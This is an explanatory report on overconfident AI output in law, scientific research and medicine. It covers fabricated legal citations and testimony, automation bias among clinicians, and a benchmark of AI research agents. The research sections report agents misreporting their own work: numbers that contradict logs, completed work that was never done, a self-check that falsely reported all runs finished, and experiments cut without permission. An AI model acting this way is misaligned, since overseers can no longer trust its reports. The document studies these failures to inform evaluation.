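Calibration in law is also largely unmeasured. There seems to be no legal counterpart to Boie and colleagues' study of medical specialties, and AA-Omniscience includes law questions but no confidence figures for them. A lawyer who sees "90% likely to succeed" in an AI system's memo therefore has little published evidence on how often such predictions come true.

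### What happened to the clients

Oscar Sandoval received a life sentence in New Mexico in 2025 for murdering the mother of his children. He had pleaded not guilty, and he appealed. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that his lawyer gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The lawyer filed the resulting brief without checking it.

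The brief from Sandoval's lawyer contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, including two police officers. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) summarises the court's order, which also lists false testimony attributed to three other people. One of them supposedly told the trial court that Sandoval had threatened him, so the brief contained invented evidence against the lawyer's own client. The brief also misrepresented two of the New Mexico Supreme Court's earlier decisions.

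A citation checker could not have found the false witnesses, because they were errors about the trial, not the law. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to find them. The case also shows that giving a model documents does not always prevent fabrication, since ChatGPT had trial materials and still produced testimony that nobody gave.

The New Mexico Supreme Court struck out all the briefs in the appeal, fined the lawyer $5,000 and appointed a public defender. The written arguments now have to start again, and the court expects to hear the case in its 2026–27 term. Sandoval had no part in the mistake. His lawyer admitted not telling him about the misrepresentations in the brief or the court's proceedings over them. If the appeal has merit, Sandoval should get a new trial, and the delay means he will wait longer for it in prison.

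In the second case, a Louisiana lawyer named Tom Withers sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, for breach of contract in a dispute over legal fees. The *Sanctions Order* from the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, dated 8 June 2026, lists six citations to non-existent cases, four in the city's filings and two in Withers's. On each side, one lawyer had used AI without checking the output, and a second had signed the filing without reviewing it.

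Opposing lawyers are supposed to test each other's arguments, but all four lawyers learned of the fake cases only when the judge told them she couldn't find the authorities. When both sides rely on unchecked AI, they provide little protection against each other's errors.

One of the city's lawyers had used research software that her firm bought for the states where it usually worked. She first said those states did not include Mississippi, then said the tool was supposed to cover the region. The court found that she had known it wasn't designed for Mississippi law. A retrieval tool can't return cases that are missing from its collection, and a well-designed one would decline to answer when the relevant cases are missing. The order doesn't establish how this software produced the fake cases.

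The same lawyer also stressed that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were not. The judge gave her no credit for this and adopted another court's description of such an outcome as a "stroke of pure luck". Even if her conclusion was right, her citations gave the court no reason to believe it.

The fake cases kept the court from ruling on the city's request to decide the dispute without a trial, and the judge cancelled the trial set for 23 March 2026. She then removed all four lawyers, which left both clients without representation. She acknowledged the hardship but considered the misconduct serious enough to justify it. She would dismiss Withers's claim unless he found a new lawyer or told the court by 7 August that he would represent himself. The lawyers' fines totalled $8,000, but Withers could have lost everything he was suing for if his claim had been dismissed,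 however strong it was.

### Errors in judges' own rulings

A false citation is more dangerous in a ruling than in a brief, because the ruling takes effect unless someone overturns it. In March 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court heard an appeal from a woman named Payne, who had been convicted of murder. The chief justice said at the hearing that the trial judge's order denying her a new trial contained at least five citations to non-existent cases, at least five more to real cases that did not support the point, and three false quotations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) traces the errors to a draft that the prosecutor had written for the judge, a common practice in American courts.

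The prosecutor told the justices that the order had changed after she submitted her draft. But Law&Crime found the same number of citations in her 37-page draft and the judge's 33-page order, and the chief justice noted that the fake cases had also appeared in one of the prosecutor's earlier briefs. Payne's appeal lawyer apologised for not noticing them and said that he sometimes doesn't read all the cases his opponent cites. The prosecutor, the trial judge and the defence all missed the errors.

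Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, admitted in 2025 that his staff had used AI to draft a flawed order, according to News From The States' *Federal judge removes attorneys from Mississippi case for irresponsible AI use*.

When a real decision mentions an invented case, even to condemn it, the case's name enters legal databases. UNC Law Library describes how the databases now have to choose a way to represent these invented cases. A lawyer or an AI agent that searches for the name will find the real decision and have to read it to learn that the case does not exist.

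## What does overconfidence do in research?

Most readers of a scientific paper see only the paper, so they have to trust that its account of the experiments matches the code and records behind it. When an AI agent runs the experiments and writes them up, it can be wrong about the world, as it can in a diagnosis or a legal memo, but it can also be wrong about its own work, for example by reporting ten runs when it did nine.

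### Fifteen open problems

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can turn a scientist's idea into a finished paper. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own work in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. One wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of the follow-ups, so the agents had no published result to copy and graders had none to check the papers against. The scientists therefore set out in advance what a successful paper would need, making 112 edits to requirements that an AI model had drafted.

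Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of requirements. All the experiments could run on a computer, and there was no time limit. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and each paper had to meet three conditions. Integrity means the paper contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims. For example, every number must trace back to a log. Completeness means the agent handed in all the required code, records and sections. Sufficiency means the work reaches the standard the scientist set. A paper met a condition only if it satisfied every requirement under it.

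None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one was complete, and none was sufficient.

| Agent's model | Papers that passed on integrity | Integrity requirements met | Other requirements met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 67% | 71% |
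| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 15 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 15 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 15 | 54% | 44% |

All-or-nothing marking lowers these scores, as it did for legal agents. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the grading in *Beyond fabrication* and counted 2,376 integrity requirements, or about 18 per paper. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement, only 15% of its papers would pass. But when Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the requirements, none of the bottom six agents' papers passed, so a single missed requirement can't explain their failures.

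The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the grading found in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 papers described work the agent had never completed. (Many papers had more than one fault.) Cruder cheating was rare, and only two papers presented typed-in results as computed ones. In typical examples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues give from the grading notes, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine.

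Newer models did better on integrity. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 6 papers and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 11, while Claude Opus 5 passed on none and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The test doesn't include the latest releases, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better still. The newer models report more honestly, but their science isn't good enough yet, since even GPT-6 Astra never met the scientists' standard.

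No human team attempted the same follow-ups, so nobody knows how many human papers would have passed. Published papers contain faulty numbers too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a program recalculated about 250,000 statistical results in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers.

### A contestant as judge

GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. It graded each one four times, and a requirement counted as met only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

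To test the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticise anonymised papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. Among the criticisms that the requirements covered, it agreed with 83% of those about major weaknesses and 64% of those about scientific quality. The test measured how often the judge confirmed faults that experts had found, but not how often it criticises sound work. It also couldn't show whether GPT-6 Astra favours its own papers, because the scientists saw none of them.

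Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers by the same rules. It passed 12 on integrity, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had passed, so the count of 114 failures depends partly on the judge. But Claude Opus 5.5 also rated OpenAI's agents well above Anthropic's own and the open models. A program that uses no language model found a similar gap, tracing 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's to their sources, compared with 8% to 17% for the other agents. GPT-6 Astra's lead is therefore probably real, though the exact pass rates are uncertain.

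### A checker with the wrong list

Claude Fable 5 ran a check on one of its projects that reported success despite a problem. The task was to improve a quantum algorithm by replacing its kernel, a mathematical function. The agent planned to test four families of kernel at sizes 6 and 7, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments listed those families only at size 7.

Later, the agent wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This checker imported the launcher's list instead of reading the plan, and looked for a result for each entry. It found results for all 41 entries, so it reported "41/41" and no missing outputs, even though the four runs at size 6 had never started. The agent kept trusting the checker in later reviews and cited its count as evidence that no experiments were outstanding.

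The checker used the same list as the launcher, so it could detect a run that had started and crashed but not one that the launcher had left out. Two language models that check each other also share errors, but here the overlap was total, so rerunning the checker would not have revealed the omission. Checking against the written plan would have revealed it with almost no effort.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs, covering all nine agents, to find out how common such behaviour is. In 58 runs they found lenient self-verification, in which the agent treats a narrow check as proof that the whole task is done or accepts a result despite contrary evidence. In 34 they found insufficient backtracking, in which the agent recognises that it has missed a requirement but documents the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21 the agent cut the work down without permission, for instance by running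 fewer experiments.

GPT-5.6 Sol did not backtrack enough in its work on a model of the forces between atoms. Its method beat the standard one when trained on 80% of the data but lost when trained on all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it had missed its main target and did worse on all three other metals. The agent then wrote the paper around these results. It was at least candid, unlike the agents in AutoResearchEval that found a critical flaw but kept their original conclusion in their reports.

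The audit can't show that these habits caused the failures, because it had almost no successful runs for comparison. In some of the 58 runs, the agent also corrected its early mistakes. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote an explanation of why its method could handle a kind of problem it hadn't trained on. It then tested that explanation, which failed, and rewrote the abstract and introduction to say that the cause was still partly unknown. Ríos-García and colleagues seldom saw older agents revise their beliefs in this way. The auditors still thought that one of Claude's new conclusions went beyond the evidence.

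According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the same agent did no better on its longer runs. Papers that failed on integrity took a median of 9.2 hours, compared with 2.3 for those that passed, because the slower agents were also the weaker ones.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

An AI agent can put a false number in a paper in two ways. It can invent the number (fabrication), or it can take a real number from its files and attach it to the wrong thing (misattribution). Both mislead the reader, but a search for invented numbers will catch only fabrication.

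Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers in *Into the Unknown* to learn whether unsupported numbers are more often misattributed or have no source. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Human annotators could trace 158 of these to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 were misattributed, meaning that they were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The remaining 6 had no source, though the agent may have computed them and never saved them. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, the misattributed share of unsupported numbers is 81%.

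In one paper, the agent reported an accuracy of 0.9992 for its new method, but that figure came from the method the new one was meant to beat. In another, it reported a standard deviation (a measure of spread) as an average error. In a third, it wrote that a technique multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. The wrong figures were worded just like the correct ones around them, and the four decimal places in 0.9992 suggest that it was carefully measured.

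Searching the agent's files for each number, the obvious automatic check, accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers, because most of them were in the files and a large set of results contains nearly any short number somewhere. Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the same extracts as the annotators, accepted almost all the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the gap between OpenAI's agents and the rest using a stricter checker they had built. The program compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. If a paper gives an entropy of 0.8749 bits and a results file has 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", the words match. The program then repeats the search with ten false values close to the real one. It certifies the number only if the match is good enough and no false value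 matches as well as the real one.

Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 (92%) were sound. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were sound too, so a reader who took "not certified" to mean "false" would usually be wrong. The program also can't assess whether the experiment behind a certified number was any good.

The official judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity highly, but the checker could certify only 14% of the agent's numbers. The judge examines a few headline figures per paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the agent reports those correctly and is careless with the rest, but they haven't labelled enough of its numbers to confirm this.

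### Right results for the wrong reasons

A paper's explanation may be wrong even when every number in it is correct. Eulig (2026) studied this problem in *Position*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, using a simulated particle detector set in ice. The detector records when particles of light arrive from a passing muon or electron. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a pattern in the arrival times that distinguishes muons from electrons.

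One good answer is the share of light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first arrival. With the detector 10 metres from the particle's path, this share averaged 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. Three of the five agents that worked without hints measured something similar, but they used the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration instead of a fixed nanosecond. Measured this way, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light, when in fact muons do.

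Their measure was misleading because its window lengthens when light arrives late. Suppose all the light from an event arrives within 10 nanoseconds, and 40% of it comes in the first quarter, or 2.5 nanoseconds. If one stray particle of light then arrives at 40 nanoseconds, the first quarter becomes 10 nanoseconds long and contains nearly all the light. The measure jumps from 40% to almost 100%, even though the early light hasn't changed. Electrons produce far more light in this detector, so they also produce more stray particles of light.

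At 10 metres the agents' method separated the particles and would have passed a test of the result alone. But by 25 metres the difference had disappeared, with both at 51%. An agent that misunderstands why its method works can't predict where the method will stop working. The fixed nanosecond is also hard to use at 25 metres, because so little light arrives, but more data could solve that problem.

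Eulig found a right result with a wrong explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 with two other leading models (4 of 8 according to the conference's listing of *Position*). When five agents received the correct formula, all five applied it properly, so their difficulty was in discovering the method.

Another five agents received a false statement about the physics along with their instructions. All five rejected it after looking at their data. One then defended its preferred measure by claiming that muon light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table showed a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds. An agent that tests other people's claims against the evidence may still not test its own, so a buyer who checks only whether a system rejects a planted error would miss this failure.

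Eulig proposes rerunning the agent's method under a condition the agent hasn't tried, such as a greater distance. This test takes little effort and exposes claims that are too general. Eulig found the other faulty explanations only by comparing them with the known right answer, which a scientist working on an open problem doesn't have. The study covers a single task and an older model, so the rates may differ for other tasks and newer models.

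### Hypotheses of no effect

Scientists sometimes propose that an effect others expect is absent, for example that a popular supplement doesn't improve memory. Researchers need some of these null hypotheses to find out where their theories fail.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked for hypotheses. The scientists who wrote those papers had proposed null hypotheses in only 0.8% of cases, but every model proposed them far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. Giving the models more of the paper, or access to the web, didn't close the gap.

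This result comes from an automatic classifier that compared the models' hypotheses with the authors' own. The survey asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses drawn from their own papers. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings. Those ratings were the standard for a second test, in which language models rated the same ideas. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. A laboratory that used one model to propose ideas and another to screen them would therefore get few warnings about bad ones.

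The gap in null hypotheses partly reflects authors' knowledge of their early results, rather than overconfidence in the models. Authors may propose a null because they have already failed to find the effect, whereas the models had no early results. The models came from eight companies, not including Anthropic, and worked in a single round without running experiments. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned to predict effects because positive findings are heavily over-represented in the published record. Training models to please users could add to this tendency, but models without that training didn't consistently propose more nulls.

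An agent that leaves out the null hypothesis becomes overconfident in the same way as a doctor who leaves a diagnosis off the list. It may take a weak result as weak support for its theory when the result is evidence that there is no effect.

### From one paper to the next

An error in a published paper can last longer than the project that produced it. Invented references are the easiest errors to count. In January 2026 the software company GPTZero reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 papers, about 1% of the more than 4,800 that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted for its 2025 meeting. A false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, and publishers hold the human authors responsible for it. But the count includes only references that somebody looked up and couldn't find. As with court filings, citations of real sources that don't support the claim are harder to detect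 and probably more common.

A false reference spreads when a second author copies it without looking it up. An agent that later searches the literature finds two papers citing the same work and may take them for independent support, although one copied the reference from the other.

False numbers spread through calculation. Suppose four studies measure how much a treatment helps, in standard deviations. Three find 0.2, and the fourth, written by an agent that copied the wrong figure, reports 0.6. A review that averages them gets 0.3. A team planning a new trial then works out how many patients it needs, and a common rule of thumb is

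Patients per group = 16 / effect²

The rule gives 400 patients per group for an effect of 0.2, but only 178 for an effect of 0.3. If the real effect is 0.2, a trial with 178 per group has a little under a 50% chance of detecting it, instead of 80%. If the trial finds nothing, one number in a paper the team may never have read may lead them to abandon a treatment that works.

Missing null results distort the record even if every published number is right. If 100 teams test a useless treatment by the usual 5% standard, about five will find an effect by chance. If only those five publish, readers see five positive studies and no negative ones. Bao and colleagues examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that never mention a null result was falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then rose in both fields. They can't say that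 AI caused the rise. When they had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts, the share of null statements didn't change, so polishing alone doesn't explain the rise.

### Cheap and decisive checks

In the same months, AI systems produced some of the most important mathematical results in decades. OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how fast a computer can solve a basic logic problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in October 2026 that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. That month, Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents had produced a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

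These systems don't need to be well calibrated, because a program rejects their mistakes before anyone relies on them. Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts at a problem and each has a 2% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. On average, 4 answers are right and 196 are wrong.

| Check | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passing answers that are right |
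| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 196 | 2% |
| Rejects 90% of wrong answers | 4 | about 20 | 17% |
| Rejects all wrong answers | 4 | 0 | 100% |

An agent that is wrong 98% of the time is a useful research tool if a perfect check filters its answers. If the check catches only nine errors in ten, about five wrong answers get through for every right one, and making more attempts doesn't improve that ratio.

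Cryptography has a similar advantage because anyone can run a proposed attack and see whether it works. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

The experiments in *Into the Unknown* were also cheap, since they all ran on computers. But the agents had no check that could settle whether the paper was right. No program can determine whether an explanation of a plasma's behaviour is correct, though simple programs can check some of the smaller things the agents got wrong, such as whether every planned run has a result. In medicine, even the experiments are expensive. A trial may take years to show whether a drug prolongs life, and a false claim can influence other research in the meantime.

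The contrast makes the agents look more different than they are, because a company announces the proofs that succeed, while Lee and colleagues counted every attempt. The system that produced the successful proofs may also have produced many confident failures that nobody outside the company saw. A proof checker also checks only the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, an important theory in particle physics, is mathematically well defined. The five outside experts who reviewed it accepted the mathematics in November, but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on.

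## Do professionals catch the errors?

Automation bias, or checking a machine's output too little, leads to two kinds of mistake. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or she may miss something because the system didn't point it out. Radiologists have made both mistakes in experiments that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*

In the first, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but it was simulated. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

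| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The second experiment tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to mark was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors.

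Experience reduced the effect in Dratsch's experiment, but it doesn't protect reliably against it. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 11 studies that compared how experts and novices responded to AI advice. Experts followed the advice less often in four studies, and the other seven found no clear relationship.

### Why people stop checking

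A colleague who says "I think the limit is six years, but look it up" tells a lawyer what to check, which an AI system that words every sentence firmly does not do. A confident tone could plausibly reduce checking for this reason, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. Abioye (2026), in *Cognitive surrender*, reports an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which users accepted confident wrong answers 80% of the time. Isolating the effect of tone would also require the acceptance rate for the same answers in hesitant wording.

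Time pressure makes it harder to check AI output. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that automation bias is a particular risk when clinicians are rushed or overloaded. Hospitals often introduce AI to relieve that pressure, but doctors can save time with it most easily by not checking its output.

Reviewers also check less when a system has a record of good answers. This is partly rational, because each right answer is evidence that the system is reliable. But when errors are rare, reviewers get little practice at finding them. If a system makes an error in one output in 50 and a lawyer reviews two outputs a day, she will encounter an error about once every five weeks. The chance that her first 34 outputs, more than three weeks of work, are all correct is 0.98³⁴, or about 50%.

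The lawyer also gets little reward for vigilance. If she approved everything unread, she would be right 98% of the time. If a careful check takes 20 minutes and finds 80% of errors, she spends about 21 hours on checks for each error she finds. That time may be well worth it for a client who could lose a case, but the client, not the lawyer, bears most of the loss from a missed error, and nobody notices a loss that a check prevented.

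### Trained physicians and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

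Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers on their list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

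The 95% interval for the 14-point difference was 8.3 to 19.7 points in the preprint. The version *NEJM AI* published in 2026 has the same scores and a narrower interval.

The difference probably understates how much a wrong recommendation affects a doctor who reads it. Half of the second group's cases came with unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points over all six cases implies a gap of about 23 points on the three with errors. Some physicians also never looked at the advice, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

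As Sánchez points out, every participant in the trial had taken the training course. Nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done, so the trial doesn't show that training is useless.

### Wrong information or trust in machines?

The trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But in a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the result shows the known effect of wrong information more than a bias towards machines.

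The trial can't show whether doctors are biased towards machines, because it compared wrong AI advice only with right AI advice. Suppose doctors score 85% with right advice from an AI system and 80% with no advice. With wrong advice, they score 74% if they think it comes from a colleague and 70% if they think it comes from an AI system. Of the 15-point gap between right and wrong AI advice, 5 points come from losing helpful advice, 6 from the harm that wrong advice does whatever its source, and only 4 from a bias towards machines. To separate these effects, a trial also needs a group that gets no advice and a group that gets the same wrong advice under a human's name.

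Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, made the second comparison with chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians significantly less accurate under either label, and radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it. This supports the reply, but the experiment predates chatbots and changed only the label, so it couldn't test whether a chatbot's long, fluent explanations make wrong advice more persuasive.

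Another study shows that doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its advice, which is why the group without advice matters. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors question simulated patients by voice. An AI assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%) where they could see it and 19 of 47 (40%) where they couldn't.

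Doctors might therefore have made most of the same errors without seeing the wrong suggestions, because a case that misleads the system can also mislead a doctor. After adjustment, the difference was 17 points (interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the study can't rule out that seeing the suggestion had no effect.

A hospital's choice of remedy should depend on why professionals follow wrong AI advice. Warnings about the weaknesses of AI might help when the cause is a special trust in machines. If people respond to any wrong advice in the same way, it makes more sense to reduce the number of errors that reach them or to have them form their own view before they see the advice.

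People can also give AI advice too little weight. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, cite a study of radiologists who underweighted it relative to their own first impressions. In the paper's own experiment, 377 members of the public judged whether people in photographs were over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they held firmly. This departs from Bayes' rule. If a recommendation is four times as likely when someone is over 21 as when they aren't, it should raise a belief of 50% by 30 points, to 80%, but a belief of 5% by only 12 points, to 17%. The pattern also appeared among participants who had been told how accurate the AI was.

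### A warning signal from other models

Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and everyone received advice with significant errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their general expectations, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

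Physicians with the aids scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The first trial found a 14-point loss by comparing wrong advice with right advice. This trial gave both groups the same wrong advice, so its result does not show that the aids repaired half of that loss.

The result is evidence that a case-by-case warning can help doctors use AI advice better. It is weaker evidence about the confidence figures a chatbot might give for its own answers, because the ratings came from other models. A chatbot that reports 95% for nearly everything would show a green light on its errors too. The trial also tested the two aids together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed some of the benefit or none.

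The planted errors may have made the signal look better than it would in a clinic. Models share many of their natural errors, but the three rating models had no particular reason to share errors that researchers had inserted. Errors were also very common, which makes a warning more likely to be correct. A light that turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones would give mostly false alarms if only 1% of recommendations were wrong.

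| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Correct red lights per 1,000 | False red lights per 1,000 | Share of red lights that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, as in the trial | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

A doctor in the first situation soon learns to take a red light seriously. In the second, nearly three out of four warnings are false alarms, so she may learn to ignore them. No trial has yet shown whether the benefit remains when errors are rare.

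### Who gives the first opinion

If AI advice sways doctors, they might do better by reaching their own diagnosis first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American clinicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system, and could then revise them. In both groups, the system could also set out where the two analyses agreed and differed.

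| Way of working | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Clinician with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from answers the second-opinion group gave before seeing the AI's output, so some of their gain may be due to looking at the case again. The two groups differed by 3.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller real difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

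This doesn't mean that seeing the AI's answer first helps a clinician catch its errors. The AI alone scored higher than the unaided clinicians, so following it more closely would have raised clinicians' scores on average. The trial had no planted errors and didn't measure how often each group rejected bad advice. One clinician did object when the system described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever, and the system conceded the point.

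Another weakness of the second-opinion order was that the AI often repeated the clinician's diagnoses, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them first, and 3% of the time when it wasn't. Both this system and the models that copied doctors' notes in Lopez and colleagues' study give a more independent check if the clinician withholds her diagnosis until they have answered.

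After clinicians in the second-opinion group saw the AI's analysis, their scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Yet 97% of them said that seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

An earlier trial with the same cases suggests that how physicians work with AI matters. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with ordinary access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the better result in their trial, but their participants also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

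### More accurate, more confident

A doctor's doubt is the last signal that could prompt a check. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) measured how doubt changed among 68 German medical students diagnosing three cases of rheumatic disease. The students who could use ChatGPT-4o first diagnosed each case without it.

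| | Correct first diagnosis | Confidence (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without ChatGPT | 32.4% | 6.1 |
| With ChatGPT | 77.5% | 7.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 71.6% | not measured |

The students with ChatGPT weren't overconfident on average. Their confidence of 7.0 out of 10 was slightly below their accuracy, while the group without it was overconfident by 28 points. Higher confidence went with more correct diagnoses in the group without ChatGPT, and also among the ChatGPT students before they used it. After they used it, the relationship was close to zero, so a supervisor couldn't have used their doubts to decide which diagnoses to check.

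ChatGPT made students less accurate on one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Before using it, 73.5% of the 34 students in the ChatGPT group diagnosed her correctly. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood disease. After the students used it, only 52.9% were correct, and the number who chose the juvenile disease had risen from 1 to 13. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer.

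Across all three cases, Roemer and colleagues count 8 harmful acceptances out of 29 wrong suggestions, and 8 harmful rejections out of 73 right ones. The first figure looks low given that 13 students ended up diagnosing the juvenile disease in a single case. It may exclude students who would have been wrong anyway.

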